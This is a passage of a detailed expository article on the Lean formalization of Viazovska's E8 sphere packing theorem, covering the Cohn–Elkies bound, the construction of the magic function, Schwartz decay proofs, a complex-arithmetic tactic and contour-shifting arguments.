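The field `separation_pos` does not appear because Lean can prove automatically that √2 is positive. To prove that distinct points of E8 are at least √2 apart, it is enough to show that every nonzero point has length at least √2, since the difference of two points of E8 is also in E8. If the coordinates are whole numbers, their sum is even. Each coordinate has the same parity as its square, so the sum of the squares is also even. If the coordinates have the form n + ½, where n is a whole number, their squares have the form n(n + 1) + ¼. Each n(n + 1) is even and the eight quarters add up to 2, so the sum of the squares is again even. The squared length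 of a nonzero point is therefore a positive even number, so it is at least 2 and the length is at least √2.

### The main theorem, and how a wrong definition could spoil it

With these definitions the main theorem is short:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The constant is at least E8's density by definition, because it is the least upper bound of the densities of all packings, including E8. The equality also requires that no packing be denser than E8, which is Viazovska's theorem. The equality allows for other packings that are equally dense, such as E8 with a single ball removed.

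To know what Lean has verified, a reader has to check this line, the definitions above and the mathlib notions they use, such as volume. The magic function and the modular forms do not appear in the statement, so a mistake in defining them could make the proof fail but could not change what it proves. A mistake in the definition of a packing is more dangerous because it could change the theorem itself, and the team's own documents contain one. *Sphere Packing in Lean* requires the centres to be at least r apart but puts balls of radius r around them, so neighbouring balls can overlap. Hariharan and colleagues print the same formula directly above the Lean code, which correctly uses radius r/2.

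If the code had followed the text, the balls of the E8 packing would have radius √2. No point of eight-dimensional space is farther than 1 from the nearest point of E8, so these balls would cover everything and the density would be 1. Since no density can exceed 1, the packing constant would also be 1. `SpherePacking.MainTheorem` would be true, with a short proof that needed neither Viazovska's function nor the linear programming bound. The kernel would accept it, and it would say nothing about sphere packing. The number π⁴/384 would have exposed the error, but it does not appear in the formal statement. (It does have to come up in the proof, since the upper bound comes out as a number that someone must compare with E8's density.)

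A definition can also be too narrow. If `SpherePacking` had required the centres to form a lattice, the theorem would have shown only that E8 is the densest lattice packing in eight dimensions, which Hans Blichfeldt had already proved in 1935.

### The linear programming bound

The upper bound comes from Cohn and Elkies (2003), in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function f by how strongly waves of each frequency y appear in it:

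f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πi⟨x, y⟩) dx,

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates. The project's version of the theorem is about Schwartz functions, which are smooth and, together with all their derivatives, shrink faster than any power of the distance grows. Let f be a Schwartz function on d-dimensional space with real values, and suppose that

1. f is not zero everywhere,
2. f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x has length at least 1,
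3. f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

Then the density of every packing in d dimensions is at most

f(0)/f̂(0) · Vol(B(0, ½)).

One dimension gives an easy example. Let f be the tent function, which falls in a straight line from 1 at the origin to 0 at distance 1 and is 0 from there on. It satisfies the second condition, and its Fourier transform is the square of sin(πy)/(πy), which is never negative. Both f(0) and f̂(0) equal 1, and the "ball" of radius ½ is an interval of length 1, so the bound is 1, or 100%. That is the right answer for intervals on a line. (The tent has corners, so it is not a Schwartz function, but Cohn and Elkies allow a wider class of functions that includes it.)

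The proof for periodic packings takes less than a page in the blueprint's chapter *Cohn-Elkies linear programming bounds*. After rescaling, the packing has separation 1. Let Λ be its lattice, V the volume of a cell, and x₁, …, x_N the centres in one cell. Now add up the values of f at the differences between centres:

S = Σ over j, k from 1 to N, Σ over ℓ in Λ, of f(xⱼ − xₖ + ℓ).

Here xₖ runs through the centres in one cell, and xⱼ + ℓ runs through all the centres in space. The argument bounds S from above and below.

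The sum S is at most N · f(0). A term equals f(0) when xⱼ + ℓ and xₖ are the same centre, which happens N times. In every other case they are different centres, at least 1 apart, so the second condition makes the term zero or negative.

**From below.** The Poisson summation formula converts a sum of f over the lattice into a sum of f̂ over the dual lattice Λ*, which consists of the points m for which ⟨m, ℓ⟩ is a whole number for every ℓ in Λ:

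Σ over ℓ in Λ of f(v + ℓ) = (1/V) · Σ over m in Λ* of f̂(m) e^(2πi⟨m, v⟩).

Applying this with v = xⱼ − xₖ and adding over all j and k gives

S = (1/V) · Σ over m in Λ* of f̂(m) · |e^(2πi⟨m, x₁⟩) + … + e^(2πi⟨m, x_N⟩)|².

The square appears because the sums over j and k are complex conjugates. It is never negative, and f̂(m) is never negative by the third condition, so dropping terms cannot increase the total. Keeping only the m = 0 term, where each of the N exponentials is 1, gives S ≥ N² · f̂(0)/V.

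Together, the two estimates give N² · f̂(0)/V ≤ N · f(0), so N/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0). By the formula for periodic packings, multiplying both sides by the volume of a ball of radius ½ turns the left side into the density. The first condition rules out 0/0 on the right, because f(0) is the integral of f̂, and that integral is positive unless f is zero everywhere.

The bound equals the density only if both estimates in this argument are equalities. For a lattice packing, this means that f is zero at every nonzero lattice point and f̂ is zero at every nonzero point of the dual lattice. E8 is its own dual, so after rescaling, both Viazovska's function and its Fourier transform must be zero at every nonzero point of E8. Those points have lengths √2, √4, √6 and so on.

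The theorem needs more hypotheses in Lean than on paper. The chapter *Cohn-Elkies Bounds* in *Sphere Packing in R^8*, a later version of the blueprint, defines the function f as complex-valued and adds two hypotheses that require f and f̂ to be real. The statement for periodic packings also requires a positive dimension, at least one centre, and a bounded region to serve as the cell.

Another hypothesis there, `Summable f`, appears to be a slip. It requires the values of f at all points of d-dimensional space to have a finite sum, although the proof uses only the points of a lattice. A continuous function that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero at uncountably many points, so this sum never converges. No function can therefore satisfy all the hypotheses, and the theorem as stated is true but applies to no function. This mistake is much less serious than a wrong definition of the balls would be,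 because anyone who tried to apply the theorem to the magic function would have to prove `Summable` for it, fail, and notice the problem. The fix is simple, because a Schwartz function always has a finite sum over a lattice.

### From the magic function to π⁴/384

Viazovska's function g has the separation of E8 built into it. It satisfies g(x) ≤ 0 for x of length at least √2, ĝ(y) ≥ 0 for every y, and g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1. The linear programming bound requires the first of these from length 1 onwards, so g has to shrink towards the origin by a factor of √2:

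f(x) = g(√2 · x).

If x has length at least 1, then √2 · x has length at least √2, and so f(x) ≤ 0. Squeezing a function by a factor of √2 in eight dimensions divides its integral by (√2)⁸ = 16, and f̂(0) is the integral of f. Hence f(0) = 1 and f̂(0) = 1/16. The rest of f̂ is a stretched copy of ĝ divided by 16, so it is still never negative. A ball of radius ½ has volume π⁴/(24 × 256) = π⁴/6144, and the bound is

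16 · π⁴/6144 = π⁴/384,

which is exactly E8's density.

*Sphere Packing in Lean* gives the rescaling the wrong way round, as f(x) = g(x/√2). This function is guaranteed to be zero or negative only when x has length at least 2, so it need not satisfy the second condition. Applying the formula to it anyway would give an upper limit of π⁴/98304, or about 0.1%, on the density of every packing, although E8 fills 25.4% of space. A human reader silently corrects a slip like this, but Lean would not accept it, because anyone using the theorem has to prove the second condition for the function they chose.

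### Poisson summation in higher dimensions

The lower-bound step used the Poisson summation formula for an arbitrary lattice in d dimensions. Mathlib's *Poisson's summation formula* gives the one-dimensional version, which equates the sum of f(n) over all integers n with the sum of f̂(n). It includes versions for several sets of assumptions, one of them for Schwartz functions.

In outline, the proof is the same in any dimension. Adding up all the translates of f along the lattice gives a function F(v) = Σ f(v + ℓ), which repeats from cell to cell and so can be written as a sum of waves whose frequencies are the points m of the dual lattice. The coefficient of each wave is the integral of F against that wave over one cell, divided by V. Since F is the sum of all the translates of f, this integral equals the integral of f against the same wave over all of space, so the coefficient is f̂(m)/V.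 Adding up the waves gives the formula.

Each of these steps needs a new argument in Lean when the line is replaced by d-dimensional space. For example, the sum defining F has to converge. A Schwartz function shrinks faster than 1/‖x‖ᵏ for any k, so it is enough that 1/‖x‖ᵏ has a finite sum over the nonzero lattice points for some k. The number of lattice points at a distance between n and n + 1 grows roughly like nᵈ⁻¹, so the sum behaves like the sum of nᵈ⁻¹⁻ᵏ over the positive whole numbers, which is finite when k is greater than d. In eight dimensions, k = 9 is enough. O'Dorney offered to take on this step. A mathematician would usually omit it, but a formal proof has to replace the rough estimate of the number of points with an inequality that holds for every lattice.

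The elementary proof the team followed in pull request 157 comes from Loukas Grafakos's textbook *Classical Fourier Analysis*. Doll's alternative came from a book by Lars Hörmander and used distributions, a generalisation of functions. Doll thought that mathlib already had nearly everything this proof needed, apart from a variant of convolution and some very easy results. The drawback was that the result would be hard to extend beyond Schwartz functions, so the team would have to prove that the magic function is a Schwartz function. Hariharan replied that they had to prove this anyway, because another part of Viazovska's argument depends on it.

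The blueprint's chapter *Facts from Fourier analysis* notes that mathlib should probably have the formula in greater generality, but states it only for Schwartz functions because they are sufficient for sphere packing. The proof is blank except for a reminder to fill it in.

By January 2026 the team had a precise Lean statement of the formula but no complete proof. On January 19, eleven days before the news from Math, Inc., Lin wrote that he would start work on the pull request shortly. In May, the *Fourier Analysis* chapter of *Sphere Packing in R^8* still marked the Lean theorem as incomplete, so Gauss's work had not yet filled this gap in that version. The formula has a minus sign in the exponent in both the chapter and Hariharan's thesis, but the correct sign is plus, as in the Lean statement. The sign makes no difference for functions that take the same value at x and −x, including the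 magic function.

### From periodic packings to all packings

The derivation above works only for periodic packings because it sums over a lattice. To cover irregular arrangements, the team needed to prove that the periodic packing constant (the least upper bound of the densities of periodic packings) equals the general packing constant. This was issue 80 on the project's to-do list, and Hariharan was trying out general-purpose AI models on it in January.

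The periodic constant cannot be larger, since every periodic packing is a packing. For the other direction, take any packing of separation r and density D and build periodic packings whose densities come as close to D as desired:

1. Divide space into cubes with sides of length s, where s is much larger than r.
2. Choose a very large ball around the origin in which the packing covers a fraction close to D. The definition of the limit superior guarantees that there are such balls, as large as one likes.
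3. The cubes lying entirely inside this ball fill almost all of it. On average, therefore, the packing covers a fraction close to D of each cube, and at least one cube must reach the average.
4. Keep that cube and discard every ball that sticks out of it. The discarded balls lie within a distance r of the cube's surface, so removing them costs at most a fraction 2dr/s of its volume.
5. Fill space with copies of the cube. The remaining balls do not cross its faces, so balls from neighbouring copies cannot overlap, and the result is a periodic packing.

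Making s large enough reduces the loss in the fourth step to as little as one likes.

On paper this is routine, and Cohn and Elkies put it in an appendix called "Technicalities about density". In Lean, every "close to" has to become an explicit estimate. The definition of density uses balls while the construction uses cubes, so the proof must also compare the two. The new packing then needs a proof for each field of `PeriodicSpherePacking`, including a proof that centres in different copies of the cube are at least r apart.

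*Sphere Packing in Lean* lists the equality as a theorem whose statement is ready to be written in Lean, and cites Cohn and Elkies's appendix instead of giving a proof. The issue was still open in the last week of January 2026.

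## Defining the magic function and proving that it decays fast

The team needed a Schwartz function g that would bring the linear programming bound down to E8's density. This required g(x) ≤ 0 for |x| ≥ √2, ĝ(y) ≥ 0 for all y, and g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1. Hariharan, advised by Mehta, wrote all the code for constructing g up to June 2025, except for the theory of modular forms.

### Why two functions are easier to find than one

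The requirements restrict g and its Fourier transform at the same time, and a change that helps with one tends to spoil the other. (Squeezing g towards the origin, for example, spreads ĝ out.) Fortunately they depend only on the lengths of x and y, so it is enough to look for a radial function, whose value at a point depends only on the point's distance from the origin. Applying the Fourier transform twice turns f(x) into f(−x), and for a radial function these are equal. The transform therefore swaps g and ĝ, and Hariharan uses this in his thesis to split g into two parts:

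g₊ = (g + ĝ)/2 and g₋ = (g − ĝ)/2.

Swapping g and ĝ leaves g₊ unchanged and turns g₋ into −g₋. Both parts are therefore eigenfunctions of the Fourier transform, meaning that the transform only multiplies them by a number, +1 for g₊ and −1 for g₋. Since g = g₊ + g₋ and ĝ = g₊ − g₋, the two parts determine both functions without another integral. The remaining task is to find one eigenfunction of each kind, called a and b, and combine them in the right proportions. Mathematicians have also looked for such functions in other dimensions, and Lautzenheiser's *A note on Fourier eigenfunctions in four dimensions* gives a modular form for building one in four dimensions.

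The functions g and ĝ must have zeros at the distances √2, √4, √6 and so on, which narrows the search further. Beyond √2, g is never positive, so at √4, √6 and the later distances it touches zero without crossing it. Its slope is also zero at these points, which makes them double zeros. The transform ĝ is never negative, so it needs a double zero at √2 too. Viazovska therefore looked for eigenfunctions with double zeros at all of these distances except √2, where a single zero is enough.

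### The formulas for a, b and g

The building blocks are functions of the form e^(πi‖x‖²z), where ‖x‖ is the length of x and z is a point in the upper half of the complex plane. When z = it, this is the bell curve e^(−πt‖x‖²). In eight dimensions its Fourier transform is

z⁻⁴ · e^(πi‖y‖²·(−1/z)),

which is another function of the same form, with −1/z in place of z and an extra factor z⁻⁴. Viazovska adds up infinitely many of these building blocks by integrating over z along a path, giving each z its own weight. The Fourier transform of the result is a similar integral with different weights. Modular forms change in a simple way when −1/z replaces z, so with weights made from them the new integral can be the old one again, up to a sign.

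In the project's version, a and b are each a sum of six integrals, I₁ + … + I₆ and J₁ + … + J₆. Each integral has the form ∫ weight · e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz:

| Integrals | Path of z | Weight in a | Weight in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| I₁, J₁ | −1 to −1 + i | φ₀(−1/(z + 1)) · (z + 1)² | ψ_T(z) |
| I₂, J₂ | −1 + i to i | φ₀(−1/(z + 1)) · (z + 1)² | ψ_T(z) |
| I₃, J₃ | 1 to 1 + i | φ₀(−1/(z − 1)) · (z − 1)² | ψ_T(z) |
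| I₄, J₄ | 1 + i to i | φ₀(−1/(z − 1)) · (z − 1)² | ψ_T(z) |
| I₅, J₅ | 0 to i | −2 · φ₀(−1/z) · z² | −2 · ψ_I(z) |
| I₆, J₆ | i straight up to infinity | 2 · φ₀(z) | −2 · ψ_S(z) |

Here φ₀, ψ_I, ψ_S and ψ_T are quotients built from modular forms and a close relative of them. The magic function is

g(x) = (πi/8640) · a(x) + (i/(240π)) · b(x).

The weights and the two coefficients come from Viazovska's *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2016). Her paper has four integrals for each function instead of six, because it uses one integral from −1 to i and one from 1 to i. Hariharan and colleagues write *b* slightly differently, with ψ_S(−1/(z + 1)) · (z + 1)² where Viazovska has ψ_T(z), and similar replacements elsewhere. The two versions are equal, but theirs makes it easy to see that *b* has the same form as *a*, with ψ_S in place of φ₀ and the opposite sign on the last integral. A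 decay proof for *a* therefore needs few changes to work for *b*.

The paths fit the Fourier transform. Replacing z by −1/z keeps i where it is, swaps −1 and 1, and sends 0 to infinity. The transform therefore exchanges I₁ + I₂ with I₃ + I₄, and I₅ with I₆, so their sum a stays the same. For b the same exchanges happen with a change of sign. (The replacement also bends the paths, and moving them back was the step that held the team up.)

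The coefficients come from the values of a and b at the origin and their slopes at distance √2. At the origin, a equals −8640i/π and b equals 0, so multiplying a by πi/8640 gives g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1. At √2, a has slope 72√2·i/π and b has slope 2√2·πi. After multiplication by their coefficients, both slopes become −√2/120. In ĝ the term with b has the opposite sign, so the slopes cancel, and ĝ gets the double zero it needs at √2. In g they add up to −√2/60, so g passes from positive to negative there. The factors of i are needed because a and b take purely imaginary values, a choice Viazovska made to simplify some of her computations.

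### Why Lean needed a path, and why the team chose rectangles

In her paper, Viazovska writes integrals "from −1 to i" without specifying a path. She doesn't need to, because the functions she integrates are holomorphic (complex differentiable) everywhere above the real line. By the Cauchy–Goursat theorem, every path that stays there gives the same value.

In Lean, one must define the integral before proving that its value doesn't depend on the path. Mathlib had good tools for integrals over real intervals but, as Hariharan and colleagues explain, too few for integrals along general paths. The team therefore had to choose a path and describe it by a function of a real variable t. For I₁ this function is z = −1 + it for t from 0 to 1, so dz = i dt.

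Functions in Lean must also have a value everywhere. The path of I₁ starts at z = −1, where the weight contains a division by zero, and φ₀ is defined only above the real line. Hariharan followed mathlib's custom and set such functions to 0 wherever they are otherwise undefined. This is harmless because the value at a single point never affects an integral.

The obvious paths from −1 to i were a quarter circle, a straight line, and two sides of a square, going up to −1 + i and then across. Hariharan started with the straight line and bounded the integral along it, but then switched to the square to make the double-zeroes formula easier to prove later. For distances beyond √2, this formula writes a and b each as sin²(π‖x‖²/2) times a single integral. The squared sine has a double zero wherever ‖x‖² is an even number. The formula's proof moves paths that run up to infinity, and mathlib already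 had the Cauchy–Goursat theorem for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides. He expected changing the definitions to be easier than proving a version of the theorem for infinite paths that involved circles or triangles.

The choice made other parts of the proof harder. The quarter circle from −1 to i lies on the unit circle, which is mapped to itself when z is replaced by −1/z, so the proof that a and b are eigenfunctions would have been easier with quarter circles. The same substitution turns the sides of the square into arcs. Hariharan knew this when he submitted the thesis, and wrote that he remained confident of finding a workaround. The square also meant bounding six integrals instead of four, and the functions describing the two horizontal pieces, I₂ and I₄, caused the trouble with changes of variables that Sacchi reported in Monticone's Bologna thread.

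On balance, the decision was still reasonable. It used a theorem already in mathlib and let work on the double-zeroes proof proceed while the eigenfunction proof was put off. But it only postponed a difficulty, which the team had still not solved when Gauss finished.

### Why g has to be a Schwartz function

Mathlib's definition says that f is a Schwartz function if it has derivatives of every order and, for all whole numbers k and n, there is a constant C such that

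‖x‖ᵏ · ‖f⁽ⁿ⁾(x)‖ ≤ C for every x.

In eight dimensions f⁽ⁿ⁾(x) is not a single number. It collects all the n-th partial derivatives of f at x.

Hariharan told Doll that the team needed the integrals to be Schwartz functions in any case, to prove that a is an eigenfunction. The team would take the Fourier transform of each integral separately, and he relied on the Schwartz property for the transform to act linearly on them.

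This slightly overstates the need, since the Fourier transform is linear on all integrable functions and Cohn and Elkies's theorem requires less than the Schwartz property. However, mathlib provides the Fourier transform as a linear map from Schwartz functions to themselves, and the team had stated its own version of the theorem for Schwartz functions. The team would have had to rebuild both to use a weaker property.

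### Four steps to bound an integral

Everything depends on how fast φ₀ shrinks high up in the complex plane. The estimate is

|φ₀(z)| ≤ C · e^(−2π·Im z) whenever Im z > ½,

where Im z is the height of z above the real line. Viazovska derives it from estimates for the coefficients in the series expansion of φ₀, which rest on deep work in analytic number theory. Hariharan's thesis has a more elementary argument. The function φ₀ is a fraction, and the coefficients in the series for its numerator grow no faster than some power of n. Its denominator is a known infinite product, which is easy to bound from below. The numerator's series starts with a multiple of e^(4πiz) and the denominator's with e^(2πiz), so the fraction behaves like e^(2πiz), whose absolute value is e^(−2π·Im z). Hariharan formalized this as a general theorem about fractions with that denominator, splitting the proof into thirteen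 smaller lemmas. He had found that short lemmas for single steps were easier to read and faster to compile than one long calculation.

With this estimate, he bounded the integrals by a four-step recipe. Here is how it works for I₁, writing u for ‖x‖²:

1. **Simplify the integrand.** Substituting z = −1 + it and taking constants outside gives I₁ = −i · e^(−πiu) · ∫ φ₀(i/t) · t² · e^(−πut) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.
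2. **Change variables.** With s = 1/t, this becomes −i · e^(−πiu) · ∫ φ₀(is) · s⁻⁴ · e^(−πu/s) ds, with s running from 1 to infinity. Now φ₀ appears only at heights of at least 1, where the estimate applies. Only I₁, I₃ and I₅ need this step, because their paths start on the real line.
3. **Bound the integrand.** The factor e^(−πiu) has absolute value 1, and s⁻⁴ is at most 1. The integrand is therefore at most C · e^(−2πs) · e^(−πu/s).
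4. **Bound the integral.** The absolute value of an integral is at most the integral of the absolute value, so |I₁| ≤ C · ∫ e^(−2πs) · e^(−πu/s) ds.

The third step takes more work for I₂ and I₄. Along the path of I₂, the height of −1/(z + 1) falls from 1 at the start to ½ at the end, but the estimate for φ₀ requires a height greater than ½. The endpoint doesn't affect the integral, but the Lean proof still has to account for it. Hariharan wrote extra lemmas to establish the condition for these two integrals.

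The fourth step needs care because Lean gives every function an integral, and sets it to 0 if the true integral is infinite or undefined. A smaller function can therefore have a larger integral. For example, when s runs from 1 to infinity, e^(−s) is less than 1 and its integral is 1/e, but the integral of the constant 1 is infinite, so in Lean it equals 0. To exclude such cases, Lean requires a proof that the larger function is integrable. For functions that are never negative, this is enough, because if the smaller function were not integrable, its integral would be 0 and the inequality would still hold. Hariharan therefore didn't have to prove that the integrals I₁ to I₆ converge before bounding them.

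The bound for I₁ shrinks faster than any inverse power of u because, when u is large, e^(−πu/s) is tiny for small s and e^(−2πs) is tiny for large s. Multiplying the bound by uⁿ makes this precise. Since (u/s)ⁿ · e^(−πu/s) can't exceed some constant C′, uⁿ · e^(−πu/s) is at most C′sⁿ. This leaves a constant times the integral of sⁿ · e^(−2πs), which is finite and does not depend on u. Viazovska instead expresses the bound through a Bessel function, a standard special function with known decay. The thesis needs only the Gamma function, for which mathlib already had the relevant formula.

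The other integrals are easier. The paths for I₂ and I₄ stay at height 1, so these integrals are at most a constant times e^(−πu), and I₆ is at most a constant times e^(−π(u + 2))/(u + 2). Hariharan put each integral in its own file and wrote the files for similar integrals so that changing the integrands and subscripts turned one into another. The same method works for b with ψ_S, which decays like e^(−π·Im z), at half the exponential rate of φ₀.

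Hariharan's thesis left parts of this recipe unfinished. He lists some integrability proofs in the fourth step as sorrys, and notes that he had not yet formalized the argument with uⁿ. The proof also had to show that the derivatives decay fast. The project's Lean file *a is a Schwartz Function* notes that the blueprint does not explain why a is smooth, and sketches a plan to differentiate inside the integrals. Each derivative with respect to u multiplies the integrand by πiz. On the first five paths |z| is at most √2, so this changes only the constants, and on the sixth e^(−2πt) outweighs any power of t. In Lean, differentiating inside an integral again requires proofs of integrability. "Integrability" was an option in all three polls for the January 2026 packathons.

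### From the half-line to eight dimensions

Viazovska bounds a and its derivatives with respect to the distance r = ‖x‖, and concludes that a is a Schwartz function. The definition of a Schwartz function, however, requires bounds on all partial derivatives in the eight coordinates of x. Hariharan calls the missing step from the one-variable bounds to the eight-variable ones "highly nontrivial".

The step from one variable to eight needs an argument, because fast decay in r = ‖x‖ does not guarantee a Schwartz function on ℝ⁸. For r ≥ 0, e^(−r) and all its derivatives shrink faster than any power of r grows. Yet e^(−‖x‖) is not a Schwartz function, because it has a sharp peak at the origin and is not differentiable there. Viazovska's functions avoid this problem because they depend on r only through r² = x₁² + … + x₈², which is a polynomial and therefore smooth at the origin.

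On paper, the rest follows from the chain rule. If F(x) = f(‖x‖²), the derivative of F with respect to x₁ is 2x₁ · f′(‖x‖²), and differentiating further always gives sums of polynomials times derivatives of f. If those derivatives shrink faster than any power, so do the sums. An analyst could fill in this step quickly, so its omission is not an error in Viazovska's proof. In Lean, however, the proof has to bound the n-th derivative for every n at once.

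The thesis states the result the team needed. Suppose that f is smooth on the half-line from 0 to infinity and that for all k and n there is a constant C such that

u^(k/2) · |f⁽ⁿ⁾(u)| ≤ C for every u ≥ 0.

Then in every dimension d, the function x ↦ f(‖x‖²) is a Schwartz function. (The exponent is k/2 because u stands for the squared length, so u^(k/2) is ‖x‖ᵏ.)

If f is a Schwartz function on the whole real line, it is easy to prove in Lean that composing f with the squared length gives a Schwartz function. Doll had already contributed a theorem to mathlib about composing a Schwartz function with a function that grows moderately, and the squared length meets its conditions. But I₁ to I₆ are not Schwartz functions of u on the whole line. The bound e^(−πu), for example, decays quickly as u increases but grows exponentially as u becomes more negative. Squared lengths are never negative, but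 Doll's theorem still requires decay in both directions.

Hariharan planned to adapt Doll's proof to functions that behave well only on a half-line. One chapter of the thesis describes the theorem for these functions as already formalized, but the chapter on the Lean code says only that a proof "should be possible" and calls the progress so far nascent. The second account seems to be the accurate one, since six months later the team was still looking for a way to prove the half-line theorem.

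#### The Whitney lemma and a simpler solution

In the autumn the team tried using the length ‖x‖ in place of its square, which again risked a sharp peak at the origin. Hassler Whitney proved that every smooth even function f(r), meaning one with f(−r) = f(r), can be written as h(r²) with h smooth. For such functions f(‖x‖) equals h(‖x‖²), so it is smooth too and has no sharp peak. Cushman worked on this lemma in pull request 227. The next step, issue 176 on the to-do list, was to extend Doll's theorem so that composing the one-variable functions with the length would give Schwartz functions.

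In late November, Cushman (2025) asked in *Whitney Extension Theorem (even in 1-d)* whether anyone had formalized a closely related result, that every smooth function on the half-line extends to a smooth function on the whole line. Michael Rothgang searched earlier discussions and found almost nothing. Yury Kudryashov suggested first proving that a smooth function can have any chosen list of derivatives at a given point. With such a theorem, one can choose a function for the negative side whose derivatives at 0 match those on the positive side. Cushman replied that he was planning to prove that theorem and that mathlib did not seem to have it yet.

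By January the team was considering a still stronger lemma. The poll for the packathon on the 20th included the question of whether every even Schwartz function could be written as a Schwartz function of r². Five days later Cushman (2026), in *Whitney/Borel Lemma Usage*, asked where the proof would use the lemma, since he could not find the place in the blueprint or the thesis. Hariharan explained the switch from the squared length to the length and said he had a sorry-free proof for the squared length when f is a Schwartz function on the whole line. He no longer thought the stronger lemma particularly valuable, because Cushman had come up with a "significantly simpler fix".

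The fix is to treat each integral as a function of the squared length u = ‖x‖² and multiply it by a smooth cutoff function that equals 1 for u ≥ 0 and 0 for u ≤ −1. The product then decays fast in both directions and is a Schwartz function on the whole real line, so Hariharan's sorry-free proof applies. The cutoff doesn't change the function on eight-dimensional space, because ‖x‖² is never negative and the cutoff therefore always equals 1.

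This works without Whitney's theorem because the integral formulas already provide an extension to slightly negative u. In J₆, ψ_S(it) shrinks like e^(−πt) while e^(−πut) grows for negative u, so the integral is finite only for u > −1. Hariharan gave −1 only as an example of where the cutoff might reach zero, and a point closer to 0, such as −½, would avoid the values of u where J₆ diverges.

Cushman had already formalized a suitable cutoff function, and on 26 January he offered to turn it into a pull request before the next day's packathon. On the 27th he wrote that he had not got to it yet. After more than seven months, the team had found a short way to fill the gap, but they had not combined the parts when the news about Gauss came three days later.

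### norm_numI, a tactic for complex arithmetic

The construction of g involves a lot of arithmetic with complex numbers, such as −1/(1 + i) = (−1 + i)/2, which gives the height of ½ at the end of I₂'s path. Lean's usual tactic for numerical calculations, `norm_num`, works well for whole numbers and fractions, but it could not calculate with i. In March 2025 Laurent (2025), in *Better automation for manipulating complex numbers?*, complained that he could not get Lean to prove (1 + i)/(1 − i) = i in one step. His proof first had to show that 1 − i is not zero. Another user then found that mathlib seemed to lack even the fact that i ≠ 1.

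By then Hariharan was working on a remedy with Edison Xie and Heather Macbeth, who had experience writing tactics for Lean. Macbeth was running a seminar on the subject at Imperial, and wrote a skeleton of the code that the other two filled in. The resulting tactic, `norm_numI`, splits every expression into its real and imaginary parts, then passes both to `norm_num`, which can handle them as real numbers.

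The thesis uses the equation (1 + i)(1 + i³) = 2 as an example. Without the new tactic, the proof had to name nine separate rules for Lean to apply, followed by a general algebra tactic. With it, the proof is two lines long (the comments are additions):

```lean
example : (1 + I) * (1 + I * I * I) = 2 := by
  -- simplify the left-hand side
  conv_lhs => norm_numI
  -- simplify the right-hand side
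  conv_rhs => norm_numI
```

The tactic takes the left-hand side apart until only single numbers and copies of i remain. It represents each by a pair (real part, imaginary part) and puts the pairs back together using two rules:

(a, b) + (c, d) = (a + c, b + d)

(a, b) · (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

The number 1 is (1, 0) and i is (0, 1), and the calculation goes as follows:

- 1 + i is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).
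- i · i is (0·0 − 1·1, 0·1 + 1·0) = (−1, 0).
- i · i · i is ((−1)·0 − 0·1, (−1)·1 + 0·0) = (0, −1).
- 1 + i³ is (1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, −1).
- The product is (1·1 − 1·(−1), 1·(−1) + 1·1) = (2, 0).

The right-hand side, 2, is also (2, 0), so the equation holds. The tactic actually leaves all simplification to the end. Until then, it represents the real part of i³ by an expression like (0·0 − 1·1)·0 − (0·1 + 1·0)·1, which is correct but hard to read. At each step it also produces a proof that the pair equals the original expression, so the kernel can check the result.

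When Hariharan described the tactic in Laurent's thread, he said it could not yet prove that i ≠ 1 or accept −1 as an exponent. It also failed on I ^ (3 + 4) = 1 because it did not add up the exponent, though that equation is false anyway, since i⁷ = −i.

By June the tactic could handle sums in exponents and negative powers. Xie (2025), in *NormNumI*, described what it covered and asked other Lean users what they wanted from it. It did not work with unknowns, so it could not deduce x·i = y·i from x = y, but one of mathlib's reviewers considered that outside the scope of such a tactic. By then the tactic had two versions. One extended `norm_num` and could prove equations between complex numbers, but it could not simplify a number inside a larger expression, such as turning e^(i·i) into e^(−1). The other, shown in the code above, could do that if the user specified where. On 10 July 2025, Xie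 announced that the tactic had been submitted to mathlib as pull request 26975.

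## Moving the paths of integration, the step that held the team up

After defining a and b as sums of six integrals each, the team had to prove that both functions have double zeros at the distances √4, √6, √8 and so on, and that the Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and turns b into −b. On paper, both proofs replace the path of an integral with another that has the same endpoints. By June 2025 the team had the Lean theorem it needed for the double zeros, but it still had no proof of the Fourier property when Gauss finished.

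### Cauchy's theorem and the meaning of "inside"

To integrate a function f along a path in the complex plane, we cut the path into short steps, multiply each step by the value of f there, add the products and let the steps shrink. The result usually depends on the route. For example, if f(z) = Im z, the height of z above the real line, then going from 0 to 1 + i by moving right and then up gives ½i, but moving up and then right gives 1 + ½i. For f(z) = z, both routes give i.

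The difference is that z is holomorphic and Im z is not. Cauchy's theorem, also called the Cauchy–Goursat theorem, guarantees that two paths with the same endpoints give the same integral if f is holomorphic on both paths and everywhere between them. Without the last condition, the integrals can differ. The function 1/z is holomorphic except at 0, and its integral from 1 to −1 is πi along the upper half of the unit circle but −πi along the lower half, because 0 lies between the two.

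A reader can see in a picture which points lie between two paths, but Lean needs a definition. The usual one relies on the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two parts, a bounded inside and an unbounded outside. This is obvious for a circle but hard to prove for every continuous curve, since such a curve can be jagged at every scale. Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture, formalized the theorem in 2007 in HOL Light, an older proof checker. Lean had no version. Hariharan recalls meeting Hales in Pittsburgh in March 2025, and that Hales's first question was how the team planned to manage without it. (A package on Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, now includes a proof.)

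The team could manage without it. The team's paths consist of a few line segments and arcs, so a handful of inequalities describes the region between them. That was enough to state the versions of Cauchy's theorem the project needed, though the team still had to prove them.

### Infinitely tall rectangles

Mathlib already had the theorem for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides. The inside of such a rectangle is the set of points whose real part lies between x₁ and x₂ and whose imaginary part lies between y₁ and y₂. If f is continuous on the whole rectangle and holomorphic inside it, except possibly at countably many points, its integral around the boundary is 0. Even a tilted rectangle would have been harder, because its inside is more complicated to describe.

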